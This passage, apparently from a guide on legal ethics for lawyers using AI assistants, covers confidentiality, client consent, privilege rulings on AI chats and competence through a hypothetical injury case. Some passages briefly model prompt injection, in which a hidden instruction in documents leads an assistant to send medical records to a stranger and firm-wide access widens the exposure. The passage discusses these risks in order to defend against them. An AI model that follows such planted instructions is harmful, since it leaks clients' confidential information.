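A lawyer who deleted a Team chat in June 2025 would reasonably have expected it to disappear within a month. A court order that later preserved the chat wouldn't have put her in breach of her duty of reasonable efforts, but OpenAI would still have held her client's information for longer than anyone had agreed. Zero retention gave better protection than a promise of prompt deletion because it left OpenAI with nothing to preserve, though it can rule out useful features such as saved history. When an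 assistant uses other companies' tools, zero retention at OpenAI covers only one of the companies that hold copies, and a court could make a similar order against the search company or the operator of the legal database.

The case also shows why the Florida Bar wants the contract to require the provider to give notice. Ordinary customers learned of the order from the news or OpenAI's website, after the company had started saving the chats.

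### Opinion 512 on consent

The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, from 2024, requires a lawyer to get a client's informed consent before entering information relating to the representation into a self-learning tool, which is an AI product that may use its users' inputs to improve. The association's committee reasoned that such a tool's later outputs could disclose one client's information to another user, directly or indirectly. A lawyer who uses the tool only to generate ideas, without entering anything about the client, doesn't need consent.

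The committee was also concerned about tools used only within one firm. A colleague on another matter might receive information from Ortiz's file, not recognise it and include it in advice to his own client. An ethical wall might also bar him from seeing that information. The same reasoning applies to an assistant that saves notes between sessions, even if its provider never trains a model on them, so a firm that asks only whether a product trains on its data could miss the risk.

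A footnote in a guide from the Illinois ARDC, the body that disciplines lawyers in Illinois, quotes the ABA committee's requirements for informed consent. The lawyer must give the client her best judgment about why she is using the tool and clearly explain its benefits. She must also give specific information about the risk, including the kinds of information she will disclose and the ways others could use it against the client. The committee rejected general, boilerplate clauses in engagement letters as insufficient.

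If Ortiz wanted to use a self-learning tool, she might tell her client that the provider would receive his medical records and her notes on what his case is worth, and could use them to improve its product. She would explain that another customer, conceivably the forklift company's lawyers, might one day see something derived from them. She would add that the tool would let her compare many more repair logs before Thursday, and that she could instead do the work by hand or with a tool that doesn't learn. A client who heard all this might well choose one of the alternatives. That may be why lawyers are tempted to use a general clause, and why such a clause fails, since it leaves out details that could change the client's decision.

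An engagement letter can still record the consent, since the objection to boilerplate is that the client may not learn enough before signing. The Washington committee, following the ABA's, calls the letter a logical place to record the discussion and any client instructions.

The Illinois ARDC provides a sample consent form and notes that a client must have the authority to consent for all the personal information the lawyer intends to process. Ortiz's client can agree to the use of his own medical records, but her file may also contain a co-worker's disciplinary record or another employee's injury report, and he can't consent for those employees.

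### Where the states differ

The Florida Bar's committee issued its opinion six months before the ABA's. Florida's version of the confidentiality rule allows a disclosure that is reasonably necessary to serve the client's interest, unless the client has specifically forbidden it. The committee still recommends that lawyers get informed consent before disclosing any confidential information to a third-party generative AI program. This recommendation is weaker than Opinion 512's consent requirement but broader, because it also covers tools that don't learn from their users. A lawyer doesn't need consent if the firm runs the model itself and the information never leaves the firm.

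*Legal ethics in the AI era* (Black, 2024) reports that the New York City Bar Association's Formal Opinion 2024-5 instead distinguishes between closed and open systems. Closed systems consist of a firm's own protected databases, while open systems share what users enter with third parties or use it for their own purposes. A lawyer needs the client's consent to use an open system. With a closed system, she must still protect confidentiality inside the firm, and she should check the terms regularly in case the vendor has started to train on her inputs.

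*NYC Bar Formal Opinion 2024-5*, a summary by the software vendor Ezel, adds that the client's consent must be knowing. It also reports that the committee declined, in a footnote, to suggest that lawyers must disclose AI built into everyday products such as Microsoft Word and Westlaw.

Ortiz's assistant can be closed for five steps of a task and open for one, so it doesn't fit neatly into either New York category. Her email, document store and AI provider may all work under contracts that make them closed. But in step 4 the assistant searches the public web, and any client information in that query goes to a search company on whatever terms it offers. The distinction is still useful if she applies it to each tool call rather than to the product as a whole.

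The Washington State Bar Association's committee leaves more to the lawyer's judgment. A lawyer may not need to discuss a tool with the client if the tool is tailored to law practice and comes with adequate promises of confidentiality. If the information is sensitive, she may have to consult the client, and sometimes she needs the client's informed consent.

One of the committee's examples is hard to reconcile with this. Lola, a personal injury lawyer, uses a legal research and drafting tool that her firm has bought and tested. She puts a client's confidential information into it without telling him, and the committee faults her for not getting his informed consent. The committee doesn't say whether the tool's contract protects confidentiality, so perhaps readers should assume it doesn't. But a cautious lawyer in Washington could easily conclude from the example that lawyers should always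 ask for consent.

In California, a lawyer generally must not enter confidential information into a generative AI product that may present material risks to confidentiality or security unless the client gives informed consent to those risks. This rule covers a product with poor security even if it never trains on users' data. It may also cover an assistant from a sound provider if its connectors have too much access. Lawyers must separately consider telling clients that they intend to use AI, and must follow any client instructions that restrict its use.

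The Alabama State Bar's *Artificial Intelligence Use* (2026) covers both generative and agentic AI, and its central position is that AI creates no new ethical duties. Any requirement to get a client's consent in Alabama therefore comes from the existing confidentiality rule.

The New York State Bar Association's *Legal Ethics Guidelines for Lawyers’ Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which its House of Delegates approved on October 31, cover consent in a guideline on communication and disclosure, separate from two guidelines on confidentiality. This separation suggests that a New York lawyer may need to talk to her client about AI even when the information is secure. Another guideline addresses agentic systems that can act. Katz (2026), in *Guidelines on artificial intelligence issued for lawyers*, quotes the association's aims for the document, which include ensuring that humans make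 legal decisions.

The table applies the more specific tests to Ortiz's assistant, assuming a business contract that rules out training.

| Bar body | When the lawyer needs consent | Ortiz's assistant |
|---|---|---|
| American Bar Association | Before entering client information into a self-learning tool | Probably no, unless its saved notes can surface in other matters |
| Florida Bar | Recommended before disclosing confidential information to any third-party program | Recommended |
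| New York City Bar Association, as Black reports | Before using an open system | Yes for web searches that contain client information, otherwise no |
| Washington State Bar Association | In some instances, depending on the sensitivity of the information and the tool | Uncertain, with the medical records a reason to ask |
| State Bar of California | Where the product may present material risks to confidentiality or security | Depends on its security and on how much it can open and send |

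Some of these bodies may put too much weight on consent. Rule 1.6(a) lists implied authorisation as an equal alternative, and lawyers rely on it constantly, for example when they email an expert witness without asking the client first. In 1999 the ABA's committee allowed lawyers to use unencrypted email for client matters because it carried a reasonable expectation of privacy. If a provider keeps the information confidential, doesn't reuse it and deletes it on schedule, its service looks a lot like email. Asking every client to approve it might discourage lawyers from using a useful tool, and clients who face too many consent forms stop reading them.

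The argument for implied authorisation is strong for a well-contained assistant but weak for a self-learning tool, whose provider also uses the information for its own benefit. The ABA's 2008 opinion on outsourcing also weighs against the argument, because its committee wouldn't extend implied authorisation to outside entities that the firm could not effectively supervise. An older Florida opinion on overseas paralegals, which the Florida Bar considers equally relevant to AI, suggests a workable middle position, in which the need for consent should generally match the degree of risk and partly depends on whether the client would reasonably expect the lawyer to handle the matter personally. That expectation will probably weaken as AI becomes routine in law offices.

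### Recording conversations

Many lawyers first give an AI product confidential information when an AI notetaker joins a call, records it, and produces a transcript and a summary. The New York City Bar Association addressed calls with clients in Formal Opinion 2025-6, issued in December 2025. According to an article in the National Law Review, under the opinion a lawyer must get the client's consent to record even in a state where the law requires only one party to agree. The association bases this on the lawyer's duty to avoid dishonesty and deceit.

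Lawyers also have a practical reason for caution. 2Civility, a website run by the Illinois Supreme Court's Commission on Professionalism, warns that clients might withhold sensitive details crucial to the case, which could lead to faulty advice.

The New York City Bar Association's *Formal Opinion 2026-2* (2026), issued in August, covers AI recording of audio and video calls with people who are not the lawyer's clients, who could include witnesses, experts and opposing lawyers. According to Law360's *NYCBA Cautions Against Recording Nonclient Calls*, the committee found such recording ethical with the other person's permission, but cautioned that this doesn't make it advisable.

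Suppose Ortiz phones a co-worker who saw the forklift tip over, and he agrees to let her notetaker record the call. His consent addresses her duty to be honest with him and any state law that requires everyone on a call to agree to the recording. It doesn't authorise her to give her client's information to the notetaker's provider. Her questions about the mast chain would reveal her theory of the case, and the transcript would preserve them word for word. She therefore has to vet the notetaker as she would any other provider, and perhaps ask for her client's consent.

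A full transcript can also hurt the client in a way brief notes would not. If the co-worker guesses wrongly at the forklift's speed and corrects himself a month later, the transcript still contains his first answer, and the other side may try to obtain it. When the opposing lawyer brings an AI notetaker to a call, a copy of the conversation goes to a company that neither Ortiz nor her client chose. She can object, or say only what she would be willing to put in a letter.

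### Limiting what the assistant can open

The State Bar of California requires lawyers to "carefully evaluate and limit" an agentic system's access to email, client files and other internal systems. It warns that a badly configured system might disclose information across matters and expose privileged material. The lawyer remains responsible for the configuration and for suitable monitoring and access controls.

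The opinion on overseas paralegals that the Florida Bar applies to AI is more exact. It says an outside paralegal service should see only the information it needs for the particular client, and nothing about the firm's other clients. Limiting an assistant to Ortiz's own permissions doesn't meet that standard, because they cover far more than one matter.

A firm can limit an assistant's access by creating a separate workspace for each matter and connecting the assistant only to that workspace, or by giving it an account that can open a single folder and expires after the deposition. If a firm-wide search index includes files behind an ethical wall, the software must check the user's permissions before it retrieves anything, because a model told to ignore walled-off passages still receives them.

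Teicher's teaching materials, hosted on the federal courts' website, list restrictions on staff access to sensitive data among the reasonable measures under Rule 5.3, along with email filtering and multi-factor authentication. The materials deal with phishing, but the same reasoning applies to an assistant that might follow a hidden instruction. Teicher adds that a lawyer who leaves security entirely to an IT department can't claim to have met her duty if obvious weaknesses remain.

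An agent that handles client intake should have even narrower access, since it doesn't need to open existing client files. NWSidebar's *New Oregon State Bar Opinion on Using AI Agents for Client Intake* (2026) describes a February opinion from the Oregon State Bar that allows law firms to use autonomous agents for intake, subject to conditions that include protecting confidential information. People may disclose a great deal to the agent before they have a lawyer, and the Washington committee advises firms to consider telling them whether the firm will keep their information confidential.

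### Limiting what the assistant can send

Under California's strictest provision for agents, a lawyer must not deploy an agentic system in a way that permits "autonomous external transmission of client information" without appropriate safeguards and human review. The state bar gives automated communications, filings and data transfers as examples of such transmission.

A drafts-only connector makes this easy to follow for Ortiz's message to the engineer, because she reads the draft, checks the address and sends it herself. The web search is harder because its queries can also send out client information. Read literally, the California provision would require someone to review each query before it is sent. With dozens of queries per task, Ortiz would either lose most of the time the assistant saves or start approving queries without reading them.

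A sensible arrangement is to keep client information out of most queries, so that only a few need review. The firm could let the assistant search freely for "forklift mast chain safety notices", but have the software hold any query containing a name from the file until Ortiz reviews it. The filter would miss some revealing queries, such as one that describes the accident without naming anyone. For those, she could turn off web search and use the legal database. The California bar doesn't define "appropriate safeguards", so a lawyer who adopts this arrangement is making a reasonable guess about what qualifies.

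Client information can also reach outsiders through the third-party tools that the provider's service uses. Ortiz's firm usually has no contract with the companies that run these tools or supply the model, so it depends on the provider to hold them to its promises. Before signing, the firm should ask for a list of these subcontractors, notice of any changes and confirmation that the same limits on training and retention bind them all. It should also find out whether it can switch off each connector and outside tool separately, because a provider's promise about its own servers may not cover a tool that the user chose to connect.

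### Two ways to set up the same assistant

Suppose Ortiz's firm has 800 matters, open and closed, and can set up the assistant in two ways under the same contract with the same provider. In the first, the assistant uses an account that can read every document and mailbox in the firm, and it can send email and search the web without showing its queries. In the second, it works in a space that contains only the warehouse worker's file and related emails. It can save drafts but not send them, and it asks before it searches for anyone named in the file.

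Whether the firm-wide version satisfies Rule 1.6(c) depends on the factors in Comment 18. One of them, the sensitivity of the information, counts heavily against it. The single-matter version already handles medical records and settlement notes, and the firm-wide version adds every other client's confidential information, including some that is behind ethical walls.

Disclosure is also more likely with firm-wide access, because a hidden instruction in any matter's documents can reach all the others, and because the assistant can open more documents that might contain one. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose each matter has a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing a successful attack, independently of the rest, and that an attack exposes everything the assistant can open. If each matter has its own closed workspace, the firm should expect 800 × 0.001 = 0.8 exposed matters. With firm-wide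 access, the chance of at least one successful attack is 1 − 0.999⁸⁰⁰, or about 55 percent, and any success exposes all 800 matters, so the expected number exposed is about 441. A real attacker would rarely take everything, but the gap is so large that the conclusion doesn't depend on that assumption.

Narrower access is cheaper and easier to set up if the firm already files documents by matter, because someone only has to connect the right folder. A firm with one shared drive and years of unsorted email would have more work, but it could start with the matters in which it uses the assistant.

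The last factor is how much the safeguard would hamper the lawyer's work. Firm-wide access has an advantage here, because the assistant might find a deposition that the same maintenance manager gave five years ago in another client's case, which would be very useful on Thursday. But that transcript may be confidential to the other client, so Ortiz would need to find out whether she could use it. She can instead ask a colleague with proper access to search for it, which takes longer but gives a person the chance to notice the confidentiality problem.

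On these facts, the single-matter version is much easier to defend. The firm-wide version would not automatically break the rule, especially if the software enforced each user's permissions and the firm tested the information barriers. But if a leak occurred, the firm would have to explain why it had not adopted an easy restriction that would have limited the damage.

### Small firms that can't audit a provider

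The Alabama State Bar applies the same obligations to solo practitioners and large firms, while recognising that their resources differ. A solo practitioner cannot inspect a technology company's servers or negotiate its standard contract. Even the State Bar of Nevada, when it reviewed Vincent AI, was left somewhat uncertain about the vendor's data sharing.

General guidance can make the problem worse. Warren (2025), in *When Ethics Opinions Play Catch-Up*, criticises the New York City Bar Association's 2024 opinion for offering "guardrails" in place of firm rules, and argues that practising lawyers need guidance they can act on. A solo practitioner who is directed to understand a product "to a reasonable degree" can't tell from that how much reading is enough.

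Rule 1.6(c) requires reasonable efforts, not an audit, and cost and difficulty are among the factors that determine what is reasonable. The Illinois ARDC does not expect lawyers to become AI experts or to research every nuance. Under Opinion 512, a lawyer may consult a colleague or outside expert who has already read and analysed the provider's terms, and the Washington committee tells lawyers to get technical help with anything beyond their training. Independent security reports can also help, if the lawyer checks that they cover the AI product and not just the company's older services.

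The Illinois ARDC's guide offers the sort of practical aid that Warren wants. It sorts tools into public, consumer, business and enterprise classes and combines these with the sensitivity of the information. In its worked example, a lawyer decides never to put confidential information into a public tool but treats business and enterprise tools as safe enough for it. Even for de-identified information, the guide advises getting informed consent before using a public tool. The example is only an illustration, but a solo practitioner could adapt it in an afternoon. She would need to check the product's terms as well as its class, because the court order against OpenAI reached a business plan.

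Comment 18 allows a client to agree to forgo a safeguard. But a lawyer who doesn't know where the information goes can't explain the risk, so the client's consent may not be informed. When a lawyer can't feasibly offer clients a choice, the Illinois ARDC encourages her to offset this with stronger safeguards, such as those enterprise products provide.

Limiting the assistant's access is probably the best safeguard, because it works even when the lawyer is wrong about the provider. Without auditing the provider, a solo practitioner can leave her mailbox disconnected, upload only the documents needed for one task, remove names where they don't matter and keep the assistant from sending anything. These limits won't protect the documents she does upload. For some information, such as an informant's identity in a criminal case, the reasonable choice may be to keep it out of the assistant altogether.

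### After a breach

The ABA's Formal Opinion 483, from 2018, sets out lawyers' duties concerning data breaches, which it defines as events that compromise material confidential client information or significantly impair a lawyer's ability to do the work. Lawyers must make reasonable efforts to monitor their systems and outside vendors for breaches. When they find one, they must act promptly to stop it and limit the damage, then make reasonable attempts to find out what happened.

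Lawyers must also tell current clients if the breach involved, or had a substantial likelihood of involving, material confidential information. The notice must give clients enough information to decide what to do next. If the lawyers can't determine how much information the intruder reached, they must say so.

If a hidden instruction had caused Ortiz's assistant to send the medical records to a stranger, Ortiz would therefore have to tell her client promptly which records it sent, when, and to what address. Ortiz's log of tool calls would contain most of that information.

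A message sent to the wrong engineer would call for a similar conversation, even without an attack. If the engineer worked for the forklift company's lawyers and passed the message to them, Rule 4.4(b) would require them to notify Ortiz promptly once they knew, or reasonably should have known, that she had sent it by mistake.

Former clients have less protection. The ABA's committee found nothing in the Model Rules that requires a lawyer to notify them of a breach, and it declined to create such a requirement, although state breach-notification laws may apply. It encouraged lawyers to agree with clients in advance on what happens to old files. Such agreements matter more when a firm-wide assistant can open files from matters that closed years ago, because those former clients may never learn of a breach.

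## Privilege: when using an AI service exposes communications to an opponent

A lawyer can follow the confidentiality rule and still have to hand her client's papers to the other side. Suppose Maya Ortiz's client, the injured warehouse worker, gives informed consent for her to put his letters into an AI product with loose confidentiality terms. She has complied with Rule 1.6, but the forklift company's lawyers can later request the letters and argue, with his consent form as their best evidence, that he waived privilege by letting an outsider have them.

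The conduct rule concerns the lawyer's care, but a judge ruling on evidence has to consider who wrote a document, why, and who has seen it. Two protections can keep the document from an opponent. Attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications between client and lawyer made to get or give legal advice. Work product protection covers material prepared for litigation, even if nobody sent it to anyone. Disclosure can forfeit either protection, which lawyers call waiver, and a client can waive without the lawyer's knowledge. If the warehouse worker pastes one of Ortiz's letters into a chatbot at home, Ortiz has broken no rule, but she may still have to fight to keep the letter from the opponent.

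### Thirty-one documents made with Claude

In October 2025 a grand jury indicted Bradley Heppner, a financial executive, on charges of defrauding investors in the public company GWG Holdings of more than $150 million. FBI agents arrested him in early November, searched his home and seized about 31 documents recording his exchanges with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. After learning that he was the target of the investigation, Heppner had used a consumer version of Claude to outline a defence strategy and what he might argue on the facts and the law. His lawyers hadn't asked him to do this, but he later shared the results with them.

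In *United States v. Heppner*, the defendant's lawyers claimed privilege because some of what he typed into the AI service had come from them, and because he had made the documents in order to talk to them and had then done so. Judge Jed Rakoff (2026) rejected the claim. He ruled orally on February 10 and gave his reasons a week later, noting that no court seemed to have faced the question before.

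Rakoff found that Claude's not being a lawyer was enough to defeat the claim to privilege. Some commentators had compared typing into Claude to typing into a cloud word processor. Rakoff replied that using a word processor isn't inherently privileged either, and that every recognised privilege requires a trusting human relationship, such as one with a licensed professional who owes the client duties and can be disciplined.

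He also found that the exchanges weren't confidential, relying on Anthropic's privacy policy as well as the fact that an outside company ran the software. In the policy, Anthropic told users that it collected their inputs and Claude's outputs, used them for training, and might disclose them to third parties, including regulators. It could disclose them in connection with disputes or litigation even without a subpoena.

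Rakoff thought the question of whether Heppner was seeking legal advice was perhaps a closer call, since Heppner apparently meant to take the results to his lawyers. But because Heppner had acted on his own, the question became whether he wanted legal advice from Claude, which disclaims giving any. The evidence for the disclaimer was that Claude, when prosecutors asked, had answered that it wasn't a lawyer. That evidence is thin because it doesn't show what Claude told Heppner, whose documents evidently contained a good deal of legal argument.

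Rakoff wrote that if counsel had directed Heppner to use Claude, Claude "might arguably be said to have functioned" like a trained professional acting as the lawyer's agent. He was drawing on *United States v. Kovel*, a 1961 case that lawyers cite for extending privilege to a helper, such as an accountant, whom the lawyer needs and supervises. The remark did not affect the outcome, because Heppner's lawyers had conceded that they gave no such direction. It also concerned only the purpose of the exchanges, so a client who used the same consumer account on his lawyer's instructions would still have to show that the exchanges were confidential despite the privacy policy.

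In a footnote that may matter more to ordinary clients, Rakoff held that even if some of what Heppner typed was privileged information from his lawyers, Heppner waived the privilege by sharing it with Claude and Anthropic. On that reasoning, the warehouse worker who pasted in Ortiz's letter could lose protection for Ortiz's advice as well as for the chatbot's reply. Sending the chats to Ortiz afterwards wouldn't help, because a document that wasn't privileged in the client's hands doesn't become privileged when a lawyer receives it.

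The work-product claim failed because no lawyer had prepared or requested the documents, and because they didn't reveal the lawyers' strategy. Heppner's counsel conceded that the documents later affected the strategy but did not reflect it when Heppner made them. In *Shih v. Petal Card* (2021), the same court had protected material that a party prepared without a lawyer's direction. Rakoff declined to follow that ruling, reasoning that the doctrine exists to protect lawyers' thinking. McGuireWoods' *Courts Begin to Address AI’s Evidentiary Issues* (2026) calls this part of the outcome surprising. The federal civil rule on work product covers material prepared by a party or its representative, but Heppner's case was criminal.

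### Rulings that protect a litigant's own chats

On the day of Rakoff's oral ruling, Anthony Patti, a federal magistrate judge in Michigan, refused to make Sohyon Warner, who was representing herself in an employment dispute, produce records of her use of AI. Patti (2026) held in *Warner v. Gilbarco* that the material was her work product and that using ChatGPT hadn't waived the protection. Showing a privileged communication to any outsider generally waives privilege, but work product loses its protection only if it goes to an adversary or is likely to end up with one. He wrote that ChatGPT and similar programs "are tools, not persons, even if they may have administrators somewhere in the ...".

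This ruling is weaker authority than its most quotable line suggests. Patti denied the companies' request as too late because they filed it 18 days after the deadline for evidence-gathering. He also found the material irrelevant, or at best too marginal to justify the demand, so the work-product ruling was a further ground for a result he had already reached. He did not decide whether chats with an AI can be privileged. In the same order, he let the companies refuse to give Warner two internal investigation reports, remarking that each side wanted the other's thought processes while shielding its own.

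Magistrate Judge Maritza Dominguez Braswell (2026) gave the fuller argument on March 30 in *Morgan v. V2X, Inc*, a Colorado employment discrimination case that Archie Morgan brought without a lawyer. The judge pointed out that the civil rule protects a party's own preparation, and that a self-represented person is both party and advocate, so there was no separation like the one between Heppner and his lawyers. She rejected the idea that a company's access to a conversation ends all privacy in it, asking whether everyone with a Gmail account had given up confidentiality too. But she ordered Morgan to name any AI tool he had used with documents V2X had marked confidential, because he hadn't shown how the name would reveal his strategy.

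A June 3 ruling by the Texas Business Court weakened one possible way to reconcile the cases, which was that Heppner had lawyers while Warner and Morgan did not. In *Tate Group Automotive v. Legacy Automotive Capital*, Kris Tate also had a lawyer but had used ChatGPT on his own. ACEDS's *Your Protective Order Wasn't Written for ChatGPT* reports that the court expressly disagreed with Rakoff and protected the chats under Texas's work-product rule, which is broader than the federal one. The court reviewed the chats privately before ruling and, according to Baker Donelson's *Are Your AI Chats Discoverable?*, protected most but not all of them.

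The next day, in *Assini v. Hayward*, a New York state court quashed subpoenas for a litigant's prompts, uploads and outputs, according to Spencer Fane's *Courts Begin Shielding AI Prompts and Outputs From Discovery* (2026). A federal court in New Mexico had already followed the Colorado ruling in April, though Baker Donelson quotes the court as doing so "at this time and for this case only".

A Florida case shows the limits of this protection. The Fontainebleau hotel in Miami Beach is suing Shmuley Boteach, a rabbi and media personality, for defamation, and the defence tried to withhold all his AI chats. According to the law firm Crowell (2026), the October 21 decision says that chats can be work product even if no lawyer directed them, but the person claiming protection must show with evidence, document by document, that he prepared each one for litigation. Law360's *Fontainebleau Wins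 Access To Some Of Rabbi's AI Chats* reports that the hotel may obtain some of the chats because they could show whether he intended to harm it, which bears on punitive damages.

Rakoff is so far in a minority on work product. None of these rulings contradicts him on privilege, because the courts decided them on work-product grounds. All of them come from trial courts and bind no other judge, and Crowell's tracker of federal cases lists no appellate decision.

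### Does it matter how the software works?

*The Intersection of Artificial Intelligence, Privacy, and Privilege*, a June 2026 task force report from the New York City Bar Association, argues that courts should look at what happens to a user's text in practice before treating it as disclosed. The report leans towards broad protection, and some of its arguments are stronger than others.

A model retains little of a single user's text, even after training on it. The report cites research finding that a passage repeated ten times in the training data is about a thousand times more likely to be reproduced than one that appears once. Another customer is therefore very unlikely to extract Heppner's notes from Claude.

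That is probably right, but it barely helps the privilege claim. Rakoff relied on what Anthropic could do with the conversations, and Anthropic would have a copy in its records whether or not the model had memorised any of them. The task force concedes in a footnote that waiver usually depends on whether the disclosure happened, not on whether the outsider can later recall the details. It also accepts that the chat log will be the important record in many disputes. The technical account draws largely on a forthcoming paper by Robert Mahari, who runs an AI company and sat on both the working group and the subcommittee that reviewed its report.

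The argument about privacy policies is stronger. Google, Microsoft, Dropbox and Box all tell customers that they may disclose data when they believe the law requires it. If such a notice destroyed confidentiality, lawyers' ordinary email would lose it too, and courts have never treated email that way. The task force adds that a privacy policy is mostly a notice the law obliges companies to publish, so reading one is hardly the same as agreeing to every disclosure it mentions. But the policy Rakoff quoted also allowed training on users' data and disclosure in disputes without a subpoena. A court could find that those terms defeat confidentiality without reaching the same conclusion about ordinary email.

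Most of the disagreement is about whether typing into Claude counts as telling somebody something. If Heppner had written his thoughts in a word processor for his lawyers, privilege might well have covered them. Rakoff distinguished such notes only because Heppner had first shared their equivalent with Claude. Bridget Mary McCormack, a former chief justice of Michigan, and Shlomo Klapper, who founded an AI platform for courts, argue that Rakoff was wrong to treat software as a party to a conversation. The NDNY Federal Court Bar Association's *Gen-AI Functions as an Interlocutor* defends Rakoff against their criticism.

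Unlike a word processor, an AI assistant can reply with a defence strategy. The New York City Bar Association's task force itself assumes that Heppner's documents consisted of Claude's statements, and it hesitates to call them "mental impressions". The analogy with private notes therefore works best for what a client types. It is weaker for the answers, which resemble unprivileged advice from a knowledgeable friend.

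The task force also points to rulings that police need a warrant for stored email and for records of a phone's past locations, even though a company holds them. These rulings suggest that judges grow more protective as they get used to a technology. But the rulings limit government searches, and the FBI had a warrant in Heppner's case.

### An English tribunal's remark

In England, the Upper Tribunal's immigration chamber has gone further than Rakoff in *UK and R (on the application of Munir) v Secretary of State* (Lindsley, Keith and Blundell, 2026). The three judges were considering whether to refer legal advisers to their regulators over false citations. One adviser mentioned that he had also put client emails and government decision letters into ChatGPT. The judges observed that this places the information "on the internet in the public domain", breaches confidentiality and waives privilege.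 They said closed tools such as Microsoft Copilot could summarise documents without these risks.

The remark isn't a holding, because nobody in the case sought the documents and the judges had no privilege claim to decide. Osborne Clarke's *Dispute resolution* describes it as the first direct comment by an English court or tribunal on what happens to privilege when someone puts protected material into an AI tool.

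The judges also misdescribed the technology. They called ChatGPT "open source", but Spencer West's *Pasting away privilege* notes that it is a proprietary service hosted by its owner. Text typed into it goes to OpenAI's servers, and other users generally can't search or browse it. *When You Upload, What Have You Disclosed?*, by the barrister Fields, argues that what actually happens to an uploaded document should change how lawyers read the case. But the judges repeated their remark in the numbered summary at the head of their decision and said that such conduct might warrant a referral to the solicitors' regulator. An English solicitor who uploads client papers to a consumer chatbot can expect an opponent to quote the decision.

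### A lawyer's own assistant

Ortiz is in a much stronger position than Heppner. She instructs the assistant as a lawyer preparing a case, and two federal rulings from California protect such material. In *Tremblay v. OpenAI* (2024), the court held that counsel's litigation prompts and the resulting outputs were opinion work product, the most strongly protected kind, because they reflected counsel's thinking. The National Law Review calls the ruling foundational. Arnold & Porter's *Emerging Framework on AI Prompts, Privilege and Discovery* (2026) reports that a 2025 ruling in a case against Anthropic similarly protected lawyers' investigative prompts. Neither case involved an assistant with access to a firm's mailbox.

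Courts have said much less about the emails and letters that a lawyer's AI assistant reads. According to the New York City Bar Association's report, no court had decided by June whether an enterprise contract preserves privilege. Debevoise's *SDNY Rules AI-Generated Documents Are Not Protected by Privilege* (2026) advises that enterprise versions should strengthen a privilege claim but do not guarantee that it will succeed.

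The inference in Ortiz's favour is still a good one. Her client's emails are communications with his lawyer, so it doesn't matter that the assistant isn't a lawyer. The only issue is whether sending them to the provider waived the privilege. If the contract bars the provider from training on the emails or disclosing them, most of the facts behind Rakoff's finding on confidentiality are missing. Because Ortiz runs the assistant herself, it also looks more like the supervised helper in *Kovel*.

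Her assistant's calls to outside tools are less certain. The New York City Bar Association's task force insists that an agent is still a tool, but it accepts that an agent connected to email or external services may route privileged information to actual third parties. It would treat that as an ordinary disclosure. None of the rulings above involved one, so what follows for Ortiz is inference:

- A web query that repeats something her client told her in confidence might waive privilege in that communication, because the search company is an outsider with no duty to him. Waiver of privilege can also extend to other communications on the same subject.
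- The same query would probably leave her work product protected, since a search company is not an adversary and is unlikely to pass the query to one.
- If the assistant types "mast chain failure" and a repair date into the search box on the forklift company's own website, the adversary receives the query directly, and that argument disappears.

Privilege is easier to defend when a communication was exposed by accident or theft. Courts generally ask whether the holder of the privilege exposed a communication on purpose or without proper care, and a federal rule of evidence limits the waiver that follows from an inadvertent disclosure if the holder took reasonable steps. A drafts-only connector and a log of tool calls would therefore help Ortiz show reasonable care, both in a privilege dispute and under the confidentiality rule. It is less clear how a judge would treat an email that the assistant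 sent because she had let it send emails, and her opponent would argue that the disclosure was a foreseeable result of her settings.

If Ortiz's expert, an engineer, asks a chatbot which repair logs matter, the forklift company may be able to obtain the prompt. Charlotin's database of rulings on AI and discovery includes a May 2026 decision in *Conservation Law Foundation v. Shell Oil*, where a federal court in Connecticut ordered the plaintiff to disclose any AI prompts its expert had used, or to certify after a diligent search that there were none. The court treated the way an expert selects documents as part of the expert's method, which the other side may examine.

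Two federal courts have also limited which AI tools the parties may use on documents they receive from each other. In Colorado, Dominguez Braswell barred both sides from putting confidential material into any AI platform unless the provider's contract:

- prohibits it from storing or using inputs to train or improve its model;
- prohibits it from disclosing inputs to third parties, except where this is essential to delivering the service and the third party accepts equally protective obligations;
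- lets the user have the material deleted on request.

Anyone relying on such a contract must keep written proof of its terms. The judge acknowledged that this would rule out most free and cheap tools and put people without lawyers at a disadvantage. It would also constrain a well-funded firm whose assistant uses connectors. An ordinary search company won't accept those obligations, so under a similar order, whenever the assistant worked with the repair logs, Ortiz would have to switch off web search or reliably keep the logs out of its queries. A federal court in Kansas went further in March. By Charlotin's account, it allowed closed AI tools but barred open ones for all material exchanged in discovery, whether or not it was marked confidential.

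### What lawyers are told to tell clients

Ortiz can choose her own software, but her client may already be asking a free chatbot about his case. The New York City Bar Association's task force tells lawyers to warn clients in writing, in engagement letters and when they take a client on, that consumer AI tools are no substitute for talking to their lawyer. It also cautions against using their "share" and "export" buttons. A shared conversation can get a public web address, and copies may remain in internet archives after the provider restricts access.

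AI services can also keep chats longer than clients expect. The task force notes that, under terms introduced in August 2025, Anthropic may keep consumer conversations for up to five years unless the user opts out of training. That is longer than many injury cases take.

A warning that chats "may not be privileged" probably won't mean much to a warehouse worker. Ortiz could tell him not to paste in her letters, describe their conversations, or ask a chatbot whether he can still claim if his leg was already weak. That last question could help the forklift company's defense. A court might protect it as his work product, as the Texas court protected most of Tate's chats, but he would first have to persuade the court that the protection applies. If he has already had such chats, she should ask to see them and tell him not to delete them, because destroying evidence could hurt him more than anything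 he typed.

A lawyer may want a client to use AI, perhaps to put two years of medical appointments in order. Debevoise recommends that clients then say in their prompts that they are acting at counsel's direction, and that the privilege log, the list of documents withheld from the other side, record this too. The statement helps prove an instruction that the lawyer really gave, so Ortiz should first send the instruction in writing and specify a tool whose terms she has read. A client who adds the statement on his own initiative is in the same position as Heppner.

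## Competence: what a lawyer must understand and check

Maya Ortiz's assistant could keep all her client's information confidential and still produce a bad outline for Thursday's deposition. It might misread a date in a repair log, overlook the most important log, or attribute a holding to a court that never made it. Ortiz is responsible for these errors under Rule 1.1, which requires her to provide the skill, thoroughness and preparation that the case reasonably needs, whatever software she uses.

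In its 2026 guidance, the State Bar of California says that before using an AI system for legal work, a lawyer must reasonably understand its capabilities, data sources, limitations, and material risks and benefits. She must then exercise independent judgment by reviewing, verifying and correcting its output. The bar stresses that, besides catching invented cases, a competent lawyer must keep control of strategy. If the assistant's outline opens with the manager's training record and leaves the broken mast chain for the last ten minutes, Ortiz must still decide whether that order is sound, even though every fact in the outline may be true.

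### What to understand about an assistant that uses tools

A lawyer who uses a plain chatbot mainly needs to know that it can write false things fluently. The California bar expects her to know more about an agentic system. For Ortiz's assistant, that means knowing:

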